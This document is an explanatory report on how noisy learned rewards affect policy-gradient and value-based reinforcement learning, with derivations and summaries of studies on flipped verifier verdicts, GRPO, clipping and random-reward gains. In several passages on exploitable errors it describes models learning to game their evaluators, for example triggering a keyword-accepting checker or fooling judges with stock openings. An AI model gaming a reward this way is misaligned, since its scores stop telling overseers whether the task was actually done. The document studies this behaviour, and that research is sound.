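# Policy-gradient versus value-based reinforcement learning under noisy learned rewards

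## Two ways to learn from a reward that is itself an estimate

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. In the classic applications, the reward was easy to measure, such as the score in a video game or the distance a simulated robot covered. Much current work aims for behaviour that nobody can write a formula for, such as a helpful answer or a natural gait. Engineers therefore train a second model to estimate how good the behaviour is, and the agent maximises that model's output. The estimate contains errors, so the agent learns from those too.

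The harm done by errors in a learned reward depends on the kind of error and perhaps also on the learning algorithm. The two dominant families of algorithm are policy-gradient and value-based methods. Policy-gradient methods adjust behaviour directly, raising the probability of actions in proportion to how well they scored. Value-based methods learn to predict how much reward each action will eventually bring, then prefer the action with the highest prediction. A wrong reward enters the two procedures at different places, so the damage may differ. This is hard to check because few experiments change only the algorithm.

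### States, actions and values

At each step the agent is in some state s, a description of its situation, and takes an action a. Its policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward r follows, and the agent moves to a new state. The agent's goal is the return, the sum of all rewards from now on:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its full value. *Part 1* of OpenAI's introductory course gives two reasons for discounting: a reward now is worth more than a reward later, and an infinite sum of undiscounted rewards may not converge.

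A value function predicts returns. V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy, and Q(s,a) is the expected return if it first takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. The advantage of the action is the difference, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s). If V(s) is 5 and Q(s,a) is 7, action a has an advantage of 2.

The same terms apply to language models. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word). Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many implementations treat the entire response as a single action, which reduces the problem to one decision and one score, and that practitioners usually drop discounting.

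### The two updates

REINFORCE is the plainest policy-gradient method. OpenAI's *Part 3* derives it in a few lines. The expected return is a sum over every possible run of the agent, each run's return multiplied by its probability, and only the probabilities depend on the policy's adjustable parameters. The gradient of a probability equals that probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Substituting this turns the sum back into an average over runs that the agent can sample by acting. The logarithm also splits each run's probability into separate terms, and those that describe the environment drop out because the policy's parameters do not affect them. What remains is

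gradient of expected return = average of Σₜ (Gₜ − b(sₜ)) ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ)

The factor ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) is the direction in parameter space that makes the action more likely. The bracket sets how far to move and whether to go along that direction or against it. Gₜ is the return observed after the action, and the baseline b(sₜ) is any number that depends only on the state. Subtracting the baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged and makes individual samples less erratic. With V(s) as the baseline, the bracket estimates the advantage. The reward enters this formula only as a multiplier, so zero-mean reward noise leaves the gradient correct on average. REINFORCE is on-policy, meaning it learns only from the current policy's behaviour.

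Q-learning starts from a consistency condition, the Bellman optimality equation. The value of an action under the best possible policy must equal the expected reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the state that comes next. Q-learning keeps an estimate of Q and moves it towards that condition after every step:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

Here s′ is the next state and α is the step size. The target in the bracket contains another estimate from the same table or network, which is called bootstrapping. It also contains a maximum, and the maximum of several noisy estimates tends to be too high (maximisation bias). Because the condition holds no matter who chose the action, Q-learning can learn off-policy, from stored experience or from another agent's behaviour.

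In a small example, a REINFORCE agent and a Q-learning agent each face one question with two possible answers, one right (true reward 1) and one wrong (true reward 0). Each episode ends after the answer. The REINFORCE agent keeps one adjustable score per answer and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function (exponentiate each score, then divide by the total). It starts with equal probabilities, a baseline of 0.5 and a step size of 1. The Q-learning agent starts with both values at 0.5 and a step size of 0.5. Both agents try the wrong answer, and the evaluator mistakenly returns a reward of 1.

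For REINFORCE, the bracket is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the gradient of the log-probability is +0.5 for the wrong answer's score and −0.5 for the right one's. The scores move to +0.25 and −0.25, which raises the probability of the wrong answer from 0.50 to 0.62. For Q-learning, there is no next state, so the wrong answer's value becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75. The table shows both agents through a second attempt at the wrong answer.

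| Evaluator's scores for the wrong answer | REINFORCE: probability of the wrong answer | Q-learning: value of the wrong answer (right answer: 0.50) | Answer with the highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.50 | 0.50 | Tie |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.75 | Wrong |
| 1, then 0 | 0.53 | 0.375 | Right |
| 1, then 1 | 0.71 | 0.875 | Wrong |

How the two agents respond matters more than the sizes of their updates, which follow from numbers picked for the example. One false score shifted the REINFORCE agent's odds, but it made a Q-learning agent that always takes the highest-valued action switch completely to the wrong answer. Even a step size of 0.01 would have caused the switch, because the two values started equal. The Q-learning agent would then never try the right answer again unless the evaluator's scores changed or the designer forced some random exploration. Bootstrapping then carries the error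 back to earlier states. If an earlier state leads to this question and γ is 0.9, its target rises from 0.45 to 0.675 before the evaluator has scored anything there.

### Where the named algorithms sit

Most algorithms in use combine the two ideas, and two useful ways to compare them are how much they bootstrap and whether they maximise over actions.

| Algorithm | What it scores an action by | Bootstraps? | Maximises over actions? | Data it learns from |
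|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | Observed return minus a baseline | No | No | Current policy |
| GRPO | Reward relative to other responses to the same prompt | No | No | Latest batch |
| PPO | Observed rewards combined with a learned V | Partly | No | Latest batch, several passes |
| SAC, TD3 | Learned Q | Yes | Approximately, through a trained policy | Stored experience |
| DQN | Learned Q | Yes | Yes | Stored experience |

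Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is commonly used to train reasoning models. It samples a group of responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If a checker accepts one response in a group of four, the accepted response gets an advantage of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6. If it accepts all four, every advantage is zero and the rewards do not change the policy.

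Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adds a learned value function, the critic, which makes it an actor-critic method, a hybrid that uses value estimates to help train a policy. PPO also takes several gradient steps on each batch, so by the later steps the data come from a slightly outdated policy. It corrects for this by weighting each action by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and it clips this ratio to a narrow band around 1 to keep any one batch from changing the policy too much. OpenAI calls the policy-gradient label "slightly inaccurate" for PPO, which improves a stand-in objective instead of following the gradient of the return. PPO is still much closer to policy-gradient methods than to value-based ones. In language-model work, both PPO and GRPO often include a KL penalty, which discourages the model's output distribution from moving away from that of a frozen reference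 copy.

Soft actor-critic (SAC) and twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient (TD3) also train a policy and a critic, but their critic is an action-value function trained on bootstrapped targets. The policy learns to produce actions to which the critic assigns high values. TD3 therefore belongs near the value-based end, despite having "policy gradient" in its name. The deep Q-network (DQN) is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table of action values.

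OpenAI's *Part 2*, written in 2018, gives the conventional comparison of policy optimisation and Q-learning. It describes policy optimisation as more stable because it directly optimises what the designer wants. Q-learning is less stable because it improves performance only indirectly, by training towards a consistency condition, but it needs less experience because it reuses old data. The claim that policy optimisation directly optimises what the designer wants depends on the reward being correct. When the reward is an estimate, a policy-gradient method directly optimises the estimate.

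The difference in the last column of the table also makes many comparisons hard to interpret. Replacing PPO with SAC changes how the algorithm uses values, how often each scored action enters an update, and how the agent explores, since SAC gives the policy a bonus for staying random. A learned reward adds a further difference when the reward model keeps changing during training, because the rewards stored with past experience go out of date. PEBBLE, a SAC-based method, recomputes all of them after each change (relabelling), while PPO discards its old data and has nothing to relabel. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, compared PEBBLE with a PPO-based method and gave both the same pre-training and the same way of choosing which behaviour to ask the teacher about. The two methods still differed in data reuse, relabelling, exploration and the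 value-based update itself, so a gap between their scores cannot be attributed to any one of these differences.

### What stands in for the reward

A learned evaluator is a trained model whose output serves as the reward. The true reward is the one the designer intends. The rest of this report concerns the gap between the evaluator's output and the true reward.

One widely used design is the preference model. People (or, in benchmarks, programs imitating people) look at two clips of behaviour and pick the better one. The designer then fits a network that assigns a reward to every step, on the assumption, due to Bradley and Terry, that

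P(clip 1 preferred to clip 0) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₀) + exp(R₁))

where R₁ and R₀ are the sums of the predicted rewards over each clip. A lead of 1 in predicted reward corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred, a lead of 2 to 88%. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the choice the person made. Only the difference between the sums enters the formula, so adding the same constant to both changes nothing, and the absolute level of the learned reward is arbitrary.

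Other evaluators don't need comparisons. A discriminator is a network trained to distinguish an expert's demonstrations from the agent's behaviour, and the agent earns reward for behaviour that it classifies as the expert's. A process reward model scores the individual steps in a chain of reasoning. A language-model judge is given a response, with or without a reference answer, and returns a verdict or a grade.

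Rule-based verifiers are the limiting case, because they involve no learning. They extract the final answer and compare it with a key, or run a program against a set of tests, but they still make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of these errors and finds that their direction depends on what a checker tests and who built it. Rules that match answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones. A string comparison may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different, and four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites mathematically identical to the reference. Unit tests tend to accept incorrect programs, because a handful of tests cannot cover every way a program can fail. Language-model judges also tend to accept wrong answers. In one study that the survey covers, single symbols and stock openings, with no answer behind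 them, raised a Llama-3-70B judge's average false acceptance rate to 80.6%. Process reward models are also sensitive to surface form. When a policy was trained against one, 43% of its gain in reward vanished once the researchers rephrased its responses.

### Sorting the errors

The size of a reward error matters less for learning than whether the error changes when the same behaviour is scored again and whether the agent can learn to cause it.

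The evaluator's output for an action can be split into parts:

output = true reward + β(s,a) + ε

The term ε is resampled noise, drawn afresh at every query with mean zero, so it averages out over repeated queries. The term β(s,a) is repeatable error, which recurs whenever the agent takes the same action in the same state, so more sampling doesn't remove it. In the two-action example, a correct 0 after a mistaken 1 moved both agents at least most of the way back. A second mistaken 1 moved both further into error, and more such data would reinforce the error.

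For a deterministic reward network, ε is zero because the same clip always gets the same reward, whether or not that reward is correct. This holds even when the network's mistakes began as pure chance. One of the simulated teachers in Lee and colleagues' benchmark gives the wrong preference at random one time in ten, which is resampled noise in the reward network's training data. Once the network has fitted those labels, any distortion they caused in its weights is fixed until the next update, so the agent receives rewards with repeatable error. Results about zero-mean noise therefore cover only part of the problem, and not the larger part for a frozen preference model. They apply more naturally to judges that sample their verdicts, though a judge that consistently favors long answers also has a β.

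The second question separates repeatable errors that stay constant from those that grow. An exploitable error is a repeatable error in the agent's favour that the agent can learn to trigger. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) created clear examples of repeatable errors by altering a checker for arithmetic problems. One version accepted any response that contained a chosen keyword. Another rejected correct answers written in a particular format, an error the agent can learn to avoid. The paper distinguishes random errors, which are independent of the query and the response once the correct verdict is known, from systematic errors, which depend on them. This classification mostly agrees with the one used here. They differ when someone flips a label at random once and stores it, because the error is random in origin but the agent encounters it on every visit.

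Even when an error is repeatable, the agent may not learn to exploit it. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, used GRPO to train small code-writing models on 250 programming tasks whose original tests, about three per task, let some wrong programs through. The same wrong program passes every time. Yet the share of reward going to false passes was at its long-run level within the first training steps, and over 400 steps it stayed flat in two model families and declined in the third. The base models already wrote the same wrong programs before training. This part of the analysis was exploratory, and the models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence about what a stronger model would find with longer training.

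### Measuring a yes-or-no evaluator

When the evaluator returns only 0 or 1, two rates describe its errors. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong responses that it accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of right responses that it rejects. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, combine them into a single number that the statistician W. J. Youden proposed in 1950:

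J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

A perfect evaluator has J = 1. An evaluator with J = 0 accepts right and wrong responses equally often, so its verdicts carry no information, and one with J below 0 accepts wrong responses more often than right ones. J is also the average score of right responses minus that of wrong ones. With a false-positive rate of 0.2 and a false-negative rate of 0.3, right responses score 0.7 on average and wrong ones 0.2, so J is 0.5, half the gap a perfect evaluator would give. Random flips also have a β, because averaging a thousand verdicts on one wrong response gives about 0.2 rather than 0. This β doesn't harm the ranking as long as J stays positive.

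J varies a good deal between real verifiers. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Gupta and Joshi report that a rule-based checker had 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, for a J of about 0.90, while a language-model verifier had 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives, for a J of about 0.50.

J is an average over the sampled responses, so it can change as the agent's responses change. For example, two verifiers might both accept every right answer and, at the start of training, a fifth of the wrong ones, which gives each J = 0.8. The first accepts wrong answers at random, so its J stays at 0.8 throughout training. The second accepts exactly those wrong answers that contain a certain phrase, so an agent that learns to use the phrase drives the false-positive rate towards 1 and J towards 0. Egashira and colleagues observed this with a verifier that accepted near misses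 in arithmetic. The false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about the fiftieth training step, after which almost every response earned full reward and the agent had little left to learn from.

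## How random reward noise affects a policy-gradient update

Random noise is the mildest kind of reward error, because the agent cannot learn to cause it. For REINFORCE, a short proof shows that the noise cancels on average, so its only effect is that training needs more samples. PPO and GRPO, which most language-model work uses, add clipping or normalisation, so the proof only partly applies to them.

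### Noise that averages to zero

Suppose an agent makes a single decision and the evaluator returns r + ε, where ε has mean zero for every state and action. The REINFORCE update is then

(r + ε − b) ∇log π(a|s) = (r − b) ∇log π(a|s) + ε ∇log π(a|s)

The first term on the right is the update without noise. In the second term, ∇log π(a|s) is a fixed vector for any given state and action, so averaging over ε gives zero for each action and therefore zero overall. The gradient estimate stays unbiased but becomes more variable. If the noise has variance σ², the second term increases the estimate's variance by σ² times the average squared length of ∇log π, divided by the number of samples.

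In longer tasks every return collects the noise from all later rewards. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, prove that the REINFORCE gradient remains unbiased for runs of H steps, and that

variance with noise ≤ variance without noise + σ²HW² / (K(1 − γ)²)

Here K is the number of independent runs, and W² is the largest squared length of ∇log π within a run, averaged over runs. The theorem assumes that the noise draws are independent of one another and of the agent's states and actions. The bound can be very loose. At γ = 0.99 the factor 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000, yet over ten steps the noise in a return has at most ten times the variance of the noise in one reward. The bound's scaling is more useful than its constant. If the standard deviation of the noise doubles, the agent needs four times as many runs to keep the added variance the same.

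In the two-answer question from the previous section, the answers are equally likely, the true rewards are 1 and 0, and the baseline is 0.5. Without noise, every sample raises the right answer's score by the same amount. Trying the right answer contributes (1 − 0.5) × 0.5 = 0.25, and trying the wrong one contributes (0 − 0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25. Reward noise with a standard deviation of 2 is multiplied by +0.5 or −0.5, so it adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each sample's contribution, four times the signal of 0.25. If the noise is Gaussian, a single sample pushes the policy the wrong way 40% of the time. Averaging 64 samples cuts the standard deviation to 1/8, half the signal, so the batch pushes the policy the wrong way about 2% of the time.

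A designer can also pay for more accurate scores instead of more runs. Timor and colleagues show that, for a fixed scoring budget, the variance that reward noise adds depends on the cost of scoring a run multiplied by the noise variance at that cost. Averaging scores from several independent judges on the same run doesn't change this product, because four judges cost four times as much and cut the noise variance to a quarter. Spending the same money on new runs reduces reward noise by as much and also averages out the randomness in the agent's behaviour, so new runs are the better choice when they are cheap to generate.

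Repeatable errors that differ between actions shift the average gradient, so none of this helps against them. An average error that is the same for all actions is harmless when there is only one decision, because it acts like a change of baseline. For example, an evaluator that scores every response to one prompt half a point too high does not change which response the policy learns to prefer.

### Flipped verdicts and the factor J

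A yes-or-no verifier's errors are not zero-mean, because a mistake can only raise the score of a wrong answer or lower that of a right one. Since right answers score J more than wrong ones on average, one line covers both:

expected verdict = false-positive rate + J × true reward

The first term is the same for every answer, so subtracting the baseline removes it, leaving the true reward multiplied by J. The average REINFORCE gradient is therefore J times the gradient under a perfect verifier. If the verifier mislabels 20% of correct answers and 20% of incorrect ones, J is 0.6 and the average push in the two-answer example falls from 0.25 to 0.15.

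GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and the flips change that too. Rad and colleagues work out the consequence for a single prompt. Let p be the probability that the model answers wrongly. The verifier accepts a share q = (1 − false-negative rate) − Jp of all responses, and the standard deviation of the verdicts is σ(p) = √(q(1 − q)). After normalisation, right answers have an average advantage J/σ(p) higher than wrong ones. The probability of a wrong answer then changes at the rate

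dp/dt = −η · (J/σ(p)) · [p(1 − p)]²

where η is the learning rate. One factor p(1 − p) appears because the comparison needs both right and wrong answers in the sample. The other appears because a given change in the scores moves the probability most when it is near one half.

Every factor other than J is positive, so the sign of J decides the outcome. When J is above zero, p falls towards 0 and the model learns. When J is zero, p does not change on average. When J is below zero, p rises towards 1 and training destroys the model's existing ability. Rad and colleagues summarise the first case as "rate, not fate", meaning that noise slows learning but does not change its end point. With J = 0.5, for example, learning takes roughly twice as many steps as it would without noise. The derivation assumes very large groups, fresh samples and small steps. It also assumes that the model sometimes answers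 correctly, because GRPO cannot reinforce an answer it never samples.

Normalising by the standard deviation makes the slowdown vary between prompts. With 10% flips in each direction, J is 0.8, and the equation gives 80% of the noise-free speed on a prompt that the model answers correctly half the time, but only about a quarter on one that it answers correctly 99% of the time. A perfect verifier's verdicts hardly vary on the second prompt, so dividing by their small standard deviation magnifies the rare failures. Random flips increase the standard deviation and remove most of that magnification.

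A KL penalty also changes the end point of training. In the simplest case, where rewards are centred on their mean but not divided by their standard deviation, training settles where the odds of a right answer equal the reference model's odds times exp(J/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If the reference model is right 20% of the time and β = 0.5, a perfect verifier (J = 1) leads to 65% accuracy and one with J = 0.5 leads to 40%. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that noise also gives a strictly lower end point when GRPO normalises the rewards. The loss can be negligible under a weak penalty; at β = 0.05, both verifiers in the example lead to more than 99.9% accuracy.

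### What happens when researchers flip the rewards

Rad and colleagues tested their prediction on Python problems. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 10,239 problems, sampling eight responses to each, with no KL penalty and with test verdicts flipped at random. The untrained model solved 12.8% of the validation problems at the first attempt. After 1,410 steps, averaged over five runs, it solved 20.8% with noise-free verdicts, 18.6% at J = 0.7, 13.4% at J = 0 and 0.16% at J = −0.1. These results match the predicted boundary at J = 0. Two passes over the data were too few to show whether the noisy runs would catch up, so the claim about end points remains untested.

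In this experiment, false positives harmed training more than false negatives did at the same J. Egashira and colleagues ran a similar comparison on arithmetic and got mixed results. The table gives accuracy after training, in per cent.

| Model and task | J | No noise | False positives only | False negatives only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, Python | 0.3 | 20.8 | 14.6 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, arithmetic | 0.8 | 85.6 | 84.0 | 85.3 |
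| Qwen3-1.7B, arithmetic | 0.5 | 85.6 | 82.2 | 84.1 |
| OLMo3-7B, arithmetic | 0.8 | 93.5 | 89.7 | 89.2 |
| OLMo3-7B, arithmetic | 0.5 | 93.5 | 87.4 | 80.0 |

The equation for p explains part of this pattern. At equal J, when most answers are wrong, false positives make the verdicts vary more than false negatives do, so they slow learning more. The order reverses once most answers are right. Rad and colleagues' model never got past 21%, so false positives should have hurt it more, and they did. At that model's starting accuracy and J = 0.3, the equation predicts that a run with only false negatives learns 2.3 times as fast as one with only false positives. In real groups of eight, the advantage shrinks to about 1.25 times, because nearly three-quarters of that run's groups would contain no accepted response and produce no update. OLMo3-7B spent much of its training above 50%, where false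 negatives should hurt more, and at J = 0.5 it lost 7 points more to them than to false positives. Qwen3-1.7B also climbed well above 50% but still lost 1 to 2 points more to false positives, so the equation does not reliably predict small differences.

Rad and colleagues connect their result, that false positives are worse than false negatives, to the last stage of training, but their own equation implies the opposite there. The share of wrong answers eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t² if there are no false negatives, but only in proportion to 1/t if there are any. A designer choosing between a strict and a lenient checker therefore can't rely on a general rule that false positives are worse, at least for random errors.

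### Flipping a whole group or a single response

The equation treats errors in the checker's verdicts as independent. Real checkers often make the same mistake on several responses to one prompt, for instance when the answer key is wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures within groups of eight responses, though hard prompts may explain some of it.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared the two situations. They trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on 374 short Python problems, each with three unit tests, and redrew the noise every time a problem came up. In one condition they inverted the test results of an entire group with probability p, and in another they inverted each response's results separately with the same probability. They scored the trained models on 90 validation problems with noise-free tests.

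Whole-group flips did little harm at noise rates up to 30%. The noise-free runs scored 89.0 out of 100, averaged over two late evaluations. The score stayed within 1 point of that at every noise rate tested from 5% to 20%, and was 2 points lower at 30%. At 40% and above it dropped substantially. The differences at low noise rates are smaller than the uncertainty in measuring them. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 4.3 points to a gain of 2.7 at 5% noise, and from a loss of 2.9 to a gain of 1.8 at 20%. The experiment is therefore compatible with no loss, but also with a loss large enough to matter in practice.

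Flipping responses separately did more damage at a much lower noise rate. With 10% noise, Qwen3 8B's best validation score was 0.864 when Plesner and colleagues flipped single responses and 0.891 when they flipped whole groups, against 0.900 without noise. GLM4 9B showed a similar gap with single-response flips, 0.866 against 0.900. J is 0.8 for both kinds of flip, so it cannot explain the difference alone. The comparison rests on two runs of Qwen3 8B and one of GLM4 9B.

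The algebra suggests why the two conditions differ. Inverting all of a group's rewards reverses the sign of every advantage, so the average advantage is (1 − 2p) times the noise-free one, and the ranking within the group is either preserved or fully reversed. Flipping rewards separately changes how the responses compare with each other. The difference is greatest in groups where every response is correct. Such a group normally produces no update, and it still produces none if all its rewards become 0. With 10% separate flips, a group of eight has a 57% chance of containing at least one false rejection. If there is exactly one, GRPO gives that correct response an advantage of −2.6 and the others +0.4. These updates cancel on average, but they add variance on problems the model has already learned, and a model that scores near 0.9 has many of those.

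A wrong answer key usually causes a checker to reject every response to a prompt, including the correct ones. The rewards in the group are then all equal, so the model learns nothing from comparing them. This wastes data but doesn't push the policy in a wrong direction, unless some responses match the wrong answer in the key.

### Some models collapse well above J = 0

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained models with PPO and flipped the rewards for a chosen share of the questions. The effect differed sharply between models. Gupta and Joshi report that with 40% of questions flipped, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, close to the 75.85% it reached without noise. They also report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where J is still 0.4 and the theory predicts slower learning rather than collapse.

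A low starting accuracy makes the same flips more harmful. If a model answers 5% of questions correctly and the verifier flips 30% of verdicts, only about one in nine of the accepted responses is right. The average gradient still points in the right direction, but the gradient from a single batch often doesn't. Low starting accuracy cannot be the whole explanation, since Qwen2.5-7B also began below 5%. The equation for p treats each prompt separately, so it leaves out how an update on one prompt changes the model's answers to others. It also has no term for what the model had already learned.

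*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found a similar split between the two model families when the wrong labels stayed fixed throughout training. It replaced the correct answers for a share of the prompts with each model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models still improved on new problems when almost all the labels were wrong. Llama models earned high training rewards but generalised worse, which suggests that they had fitted the wrong answers. These errors were repeatable, so the result does not explain the collapse that Lv and colleagues reported, but it makes a general tolerance threshold for GRPO or PPO less plausible.

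The effect of noise also depends on the training set-up. El Mansouri and colleagues flipped rewards independently and trained for a fixed number of passes, with a KL penalty but without clipping the probability ratio. According to Gupta and Joshi, scores fell by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. When El Mansouri and colleagues restored clipping in a short test, the noisy baseline gained about 6 points. A large drop in this experiment may therefore reflect the noise, the model or the lack of clipping.

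*VIMPO* (2026) is one of the few papers to compare GRPO with a method, also called VIMPO, in which the reward reaches the policy indirectly, through a value loss. Flipping 25% of the rewards lowered the accuracy of both methods, and VIMPO stayed ahead of GRPO on every benchmark. The paper suggests that VIMPO's update is less sensitive to individual wrong rewards because it isn't proportional to them. But the two methods construct the whole update differently, so the gap between them under noise does not isolate the effect of that mechanism.

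### Where clipping and normalisation break the proof

The unbiasedness proof applies only if the reward enters the update solely as a multiplier. GRPO breaks this condition by dividing by the group's standard deviation, because one response's reward then changes the weight on all the others. In a group of eight, for example, a single accepted response has an advantage of 2.6, while four accepted responses have an advantage of 1 each. The average GRPO gradient under flipped rewards is therefore no longer J times the noise-free gradient, although it still favours right answers when J is positive.

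Clipping can also make rewards that carry no information favour whatever the model already tends to do. PPO and GRPO stop pushing a token once its probability has risen or fallen by a set fraction within a batch, often 20%. A token with probability 0.001 reaches the upper limit at 0.0012, but a token with probability 0.9 never reaches it, because its probability can rise by at most 11%. After a randomly high reward, the common token can therefore keep gaining for the rest of the batch while the rare one stops. The lower limit affects both tokens, so after a randomly low reward each stops at a 20% fall.

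Oertell, Zhan and colleagues used random rewards to test whether algorithms follow the true gradient. If a coin toss decides every reward, all policies are equally good, so the true gradient is zero. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH dataset with four algorithms. Accuracy stayed flat under RLOO, which is REINFORCE with the other responses' mean reward as its baseline, and under REBEL, which fits changes in log-probability to differences in reward. Accuracy changed considerably under PPO and GRPO, and one GRPO run improved while another got worse.

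Opposite movements in two runs could come from variance as easily as from bias. The second test, which used two equally good actions and no language model, separates these explanations more clearly. GRPO drifted towards whichever action was more likely at the start, while REINFORCE showed no such tendency.

Normalisation alone cannot cause that drift. When rewards are coin tosses, they don't depend on the responses, so every response in a GRPO group has the same expected advantage. The advantages sum to zero across the group, so that expectation is zero. The first gradient step on a fresh batch is therefore unbiased, whether or not the advantages are divided by the group's standard deviation of rewards. Bias can enter only at later steps on the same batch, once the policy has moved far enough for clipping to take effect, so an implementation that takes one step per batch should not show the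 drift.

Clipping is still useful, judging by El Mansouri and colleagues' 6 points. It limits how far one batch of wrong rewards can move the policy, and a small bias may be acceptable in return. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates the effects of the two clipping limits on entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability. The upper limit makes the policy more concentrated and the lower limit makes it less so, so a designer can change the direction of the bias by setting the two limits separately.

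### Models that improve under random rewards

Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Shao and colleagues in which random rewards, which carry no information about correctness, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards. Most of Qwen's gains disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's release.

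Shao and colleagues argue that clipping strengthened a habit the model already had, reasoning in the style of computer code, which happens to work well on mathematics. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* also attributes the gains to clipping that concentrates the policy, and reports this mechanism in many model families. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) instead finds the clipping bias too small to provide a learning signal and attributes the gains to the strength of the model, since a model that is mostly right produces fewer wrong answers that random rewards could reinforce.

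Memorised test questions may also explain some of the gains from random rewards. Given the first 60% of a problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, against 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. However, *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports gains from random rewards on logic tasks with no sign of contamination, provided the base model was already good at that type of task.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that the starting model matters. It compares two saved versions of OLMo-2 7B, one from the end of general pre-training and one trained on a further 5 billion tokens of more selective data. The test used newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised. In 16 paired runs, both versions trained on identical stored responses with identical random rewards. When the responses came from the later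 version, the earlier version gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7. Differences in the responses or rewards cannot explain this gap, because both versions received the same ones.

The effect of random rewards varied widely between runs and between versions of the model. When the later version generated its own responses, random rewards raised its accuracy from 13.5% by an average of 26.8 points, but the gain came from four of the eight runs, which reached between 59% and 77.5%. Across twelve versions from that phase of training, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points for only three of them. An experiment on one version with one or two seeds could therefore have shown a large gain, a loss or almost no effect.

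Average accuracy can change even when the average gradient is zero, and even without clipping. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of answering correctly, and random updates raise or lower the difference between its scores for the right and wrong answers by 1 with equal probability. Its chance of being right becomes 40% or 8%, which averages 24%. The average rises because, starting from 20%, raising the score difference by 1 adds more probability than lowering it by 1 removes. At a starting accuracy of 80%, the same updates lower the average to 76%. This simple model doesn't account for Mao and colleagues' largest gains, but it shows why random updates can help a weak model on average while producing very different results in individual runs.

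The prompt's content also affected the result. Mao and colleagues replaced the arithmetic questions with random tokens and used random rewards to train another version of OLMo-2, which had 20.5% accuracy before training. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs reached 68.5%. When they removed it, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Neither condition gave the model a real question to answer, so the gains must have come from abilities the model already had, perhaps just from producing its reasoning and final answer more reliably.

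These results cast doubt on any claim of noise tolerance that rests on a Qwen model improving at mathematics, because the model might have improved even if the reward carried no information. A run at J = 0 is the natural control. Gupta and Joshi report that in Lv and colleagues' J = 0 run, with half the questions flipped, Qwen2.5-7B did not learn. Rad and colleagues' model gained only 0.6 points at J = 0. So in both experiments, most of the improvement at higher J came from the information that remained in the noisy reward.

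## How random reward noise affects learned action values

Random reward noise leaves the REINFORCE gradient correct on average from the first sample. Q-learning's values eventually converge to the correct values for the mean reward if the agent keeps trying every action and reduces its step size at a suitable rate. Before they converge, which can take longer than any realistic training run, they tend to be too high because each update takes the maximum of several noisy estimates.

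### What averaging achieves

Suppose an action ends the episode and the agent uses a step size of 1/n on the nth visit. The Q-learning update then computes a running average of the rewards, so rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 1 give a value of 0.75. If the noise in one reward has standard deviation σ, the noise in the average has standard deviation σ/√n.

Convergence also holds when actions lead to further states. Van Hasselt's *Double Q-learning* lists the usual conditions. There must be finitely many states and actions, the values must be stored in a table, the rewards must have finite variance, and the agent must try every action in every state infinitely often. The step sizes for each action must also have an infinite sum, so that the estimate can recover from any bad starting value, and their squares must have a finite sum, so that the effect of the noise shrinks to zero. A step size of 1/n meets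 both requirements.

Q-learning's action values converge to those for the average noisy reward, even if that average differs from the true reward. In a task with a single decision and randomly flipped verdicts, Q-learning therefore learns to prefer the right answer whenever J is positive, the same threshold as for GRPO.

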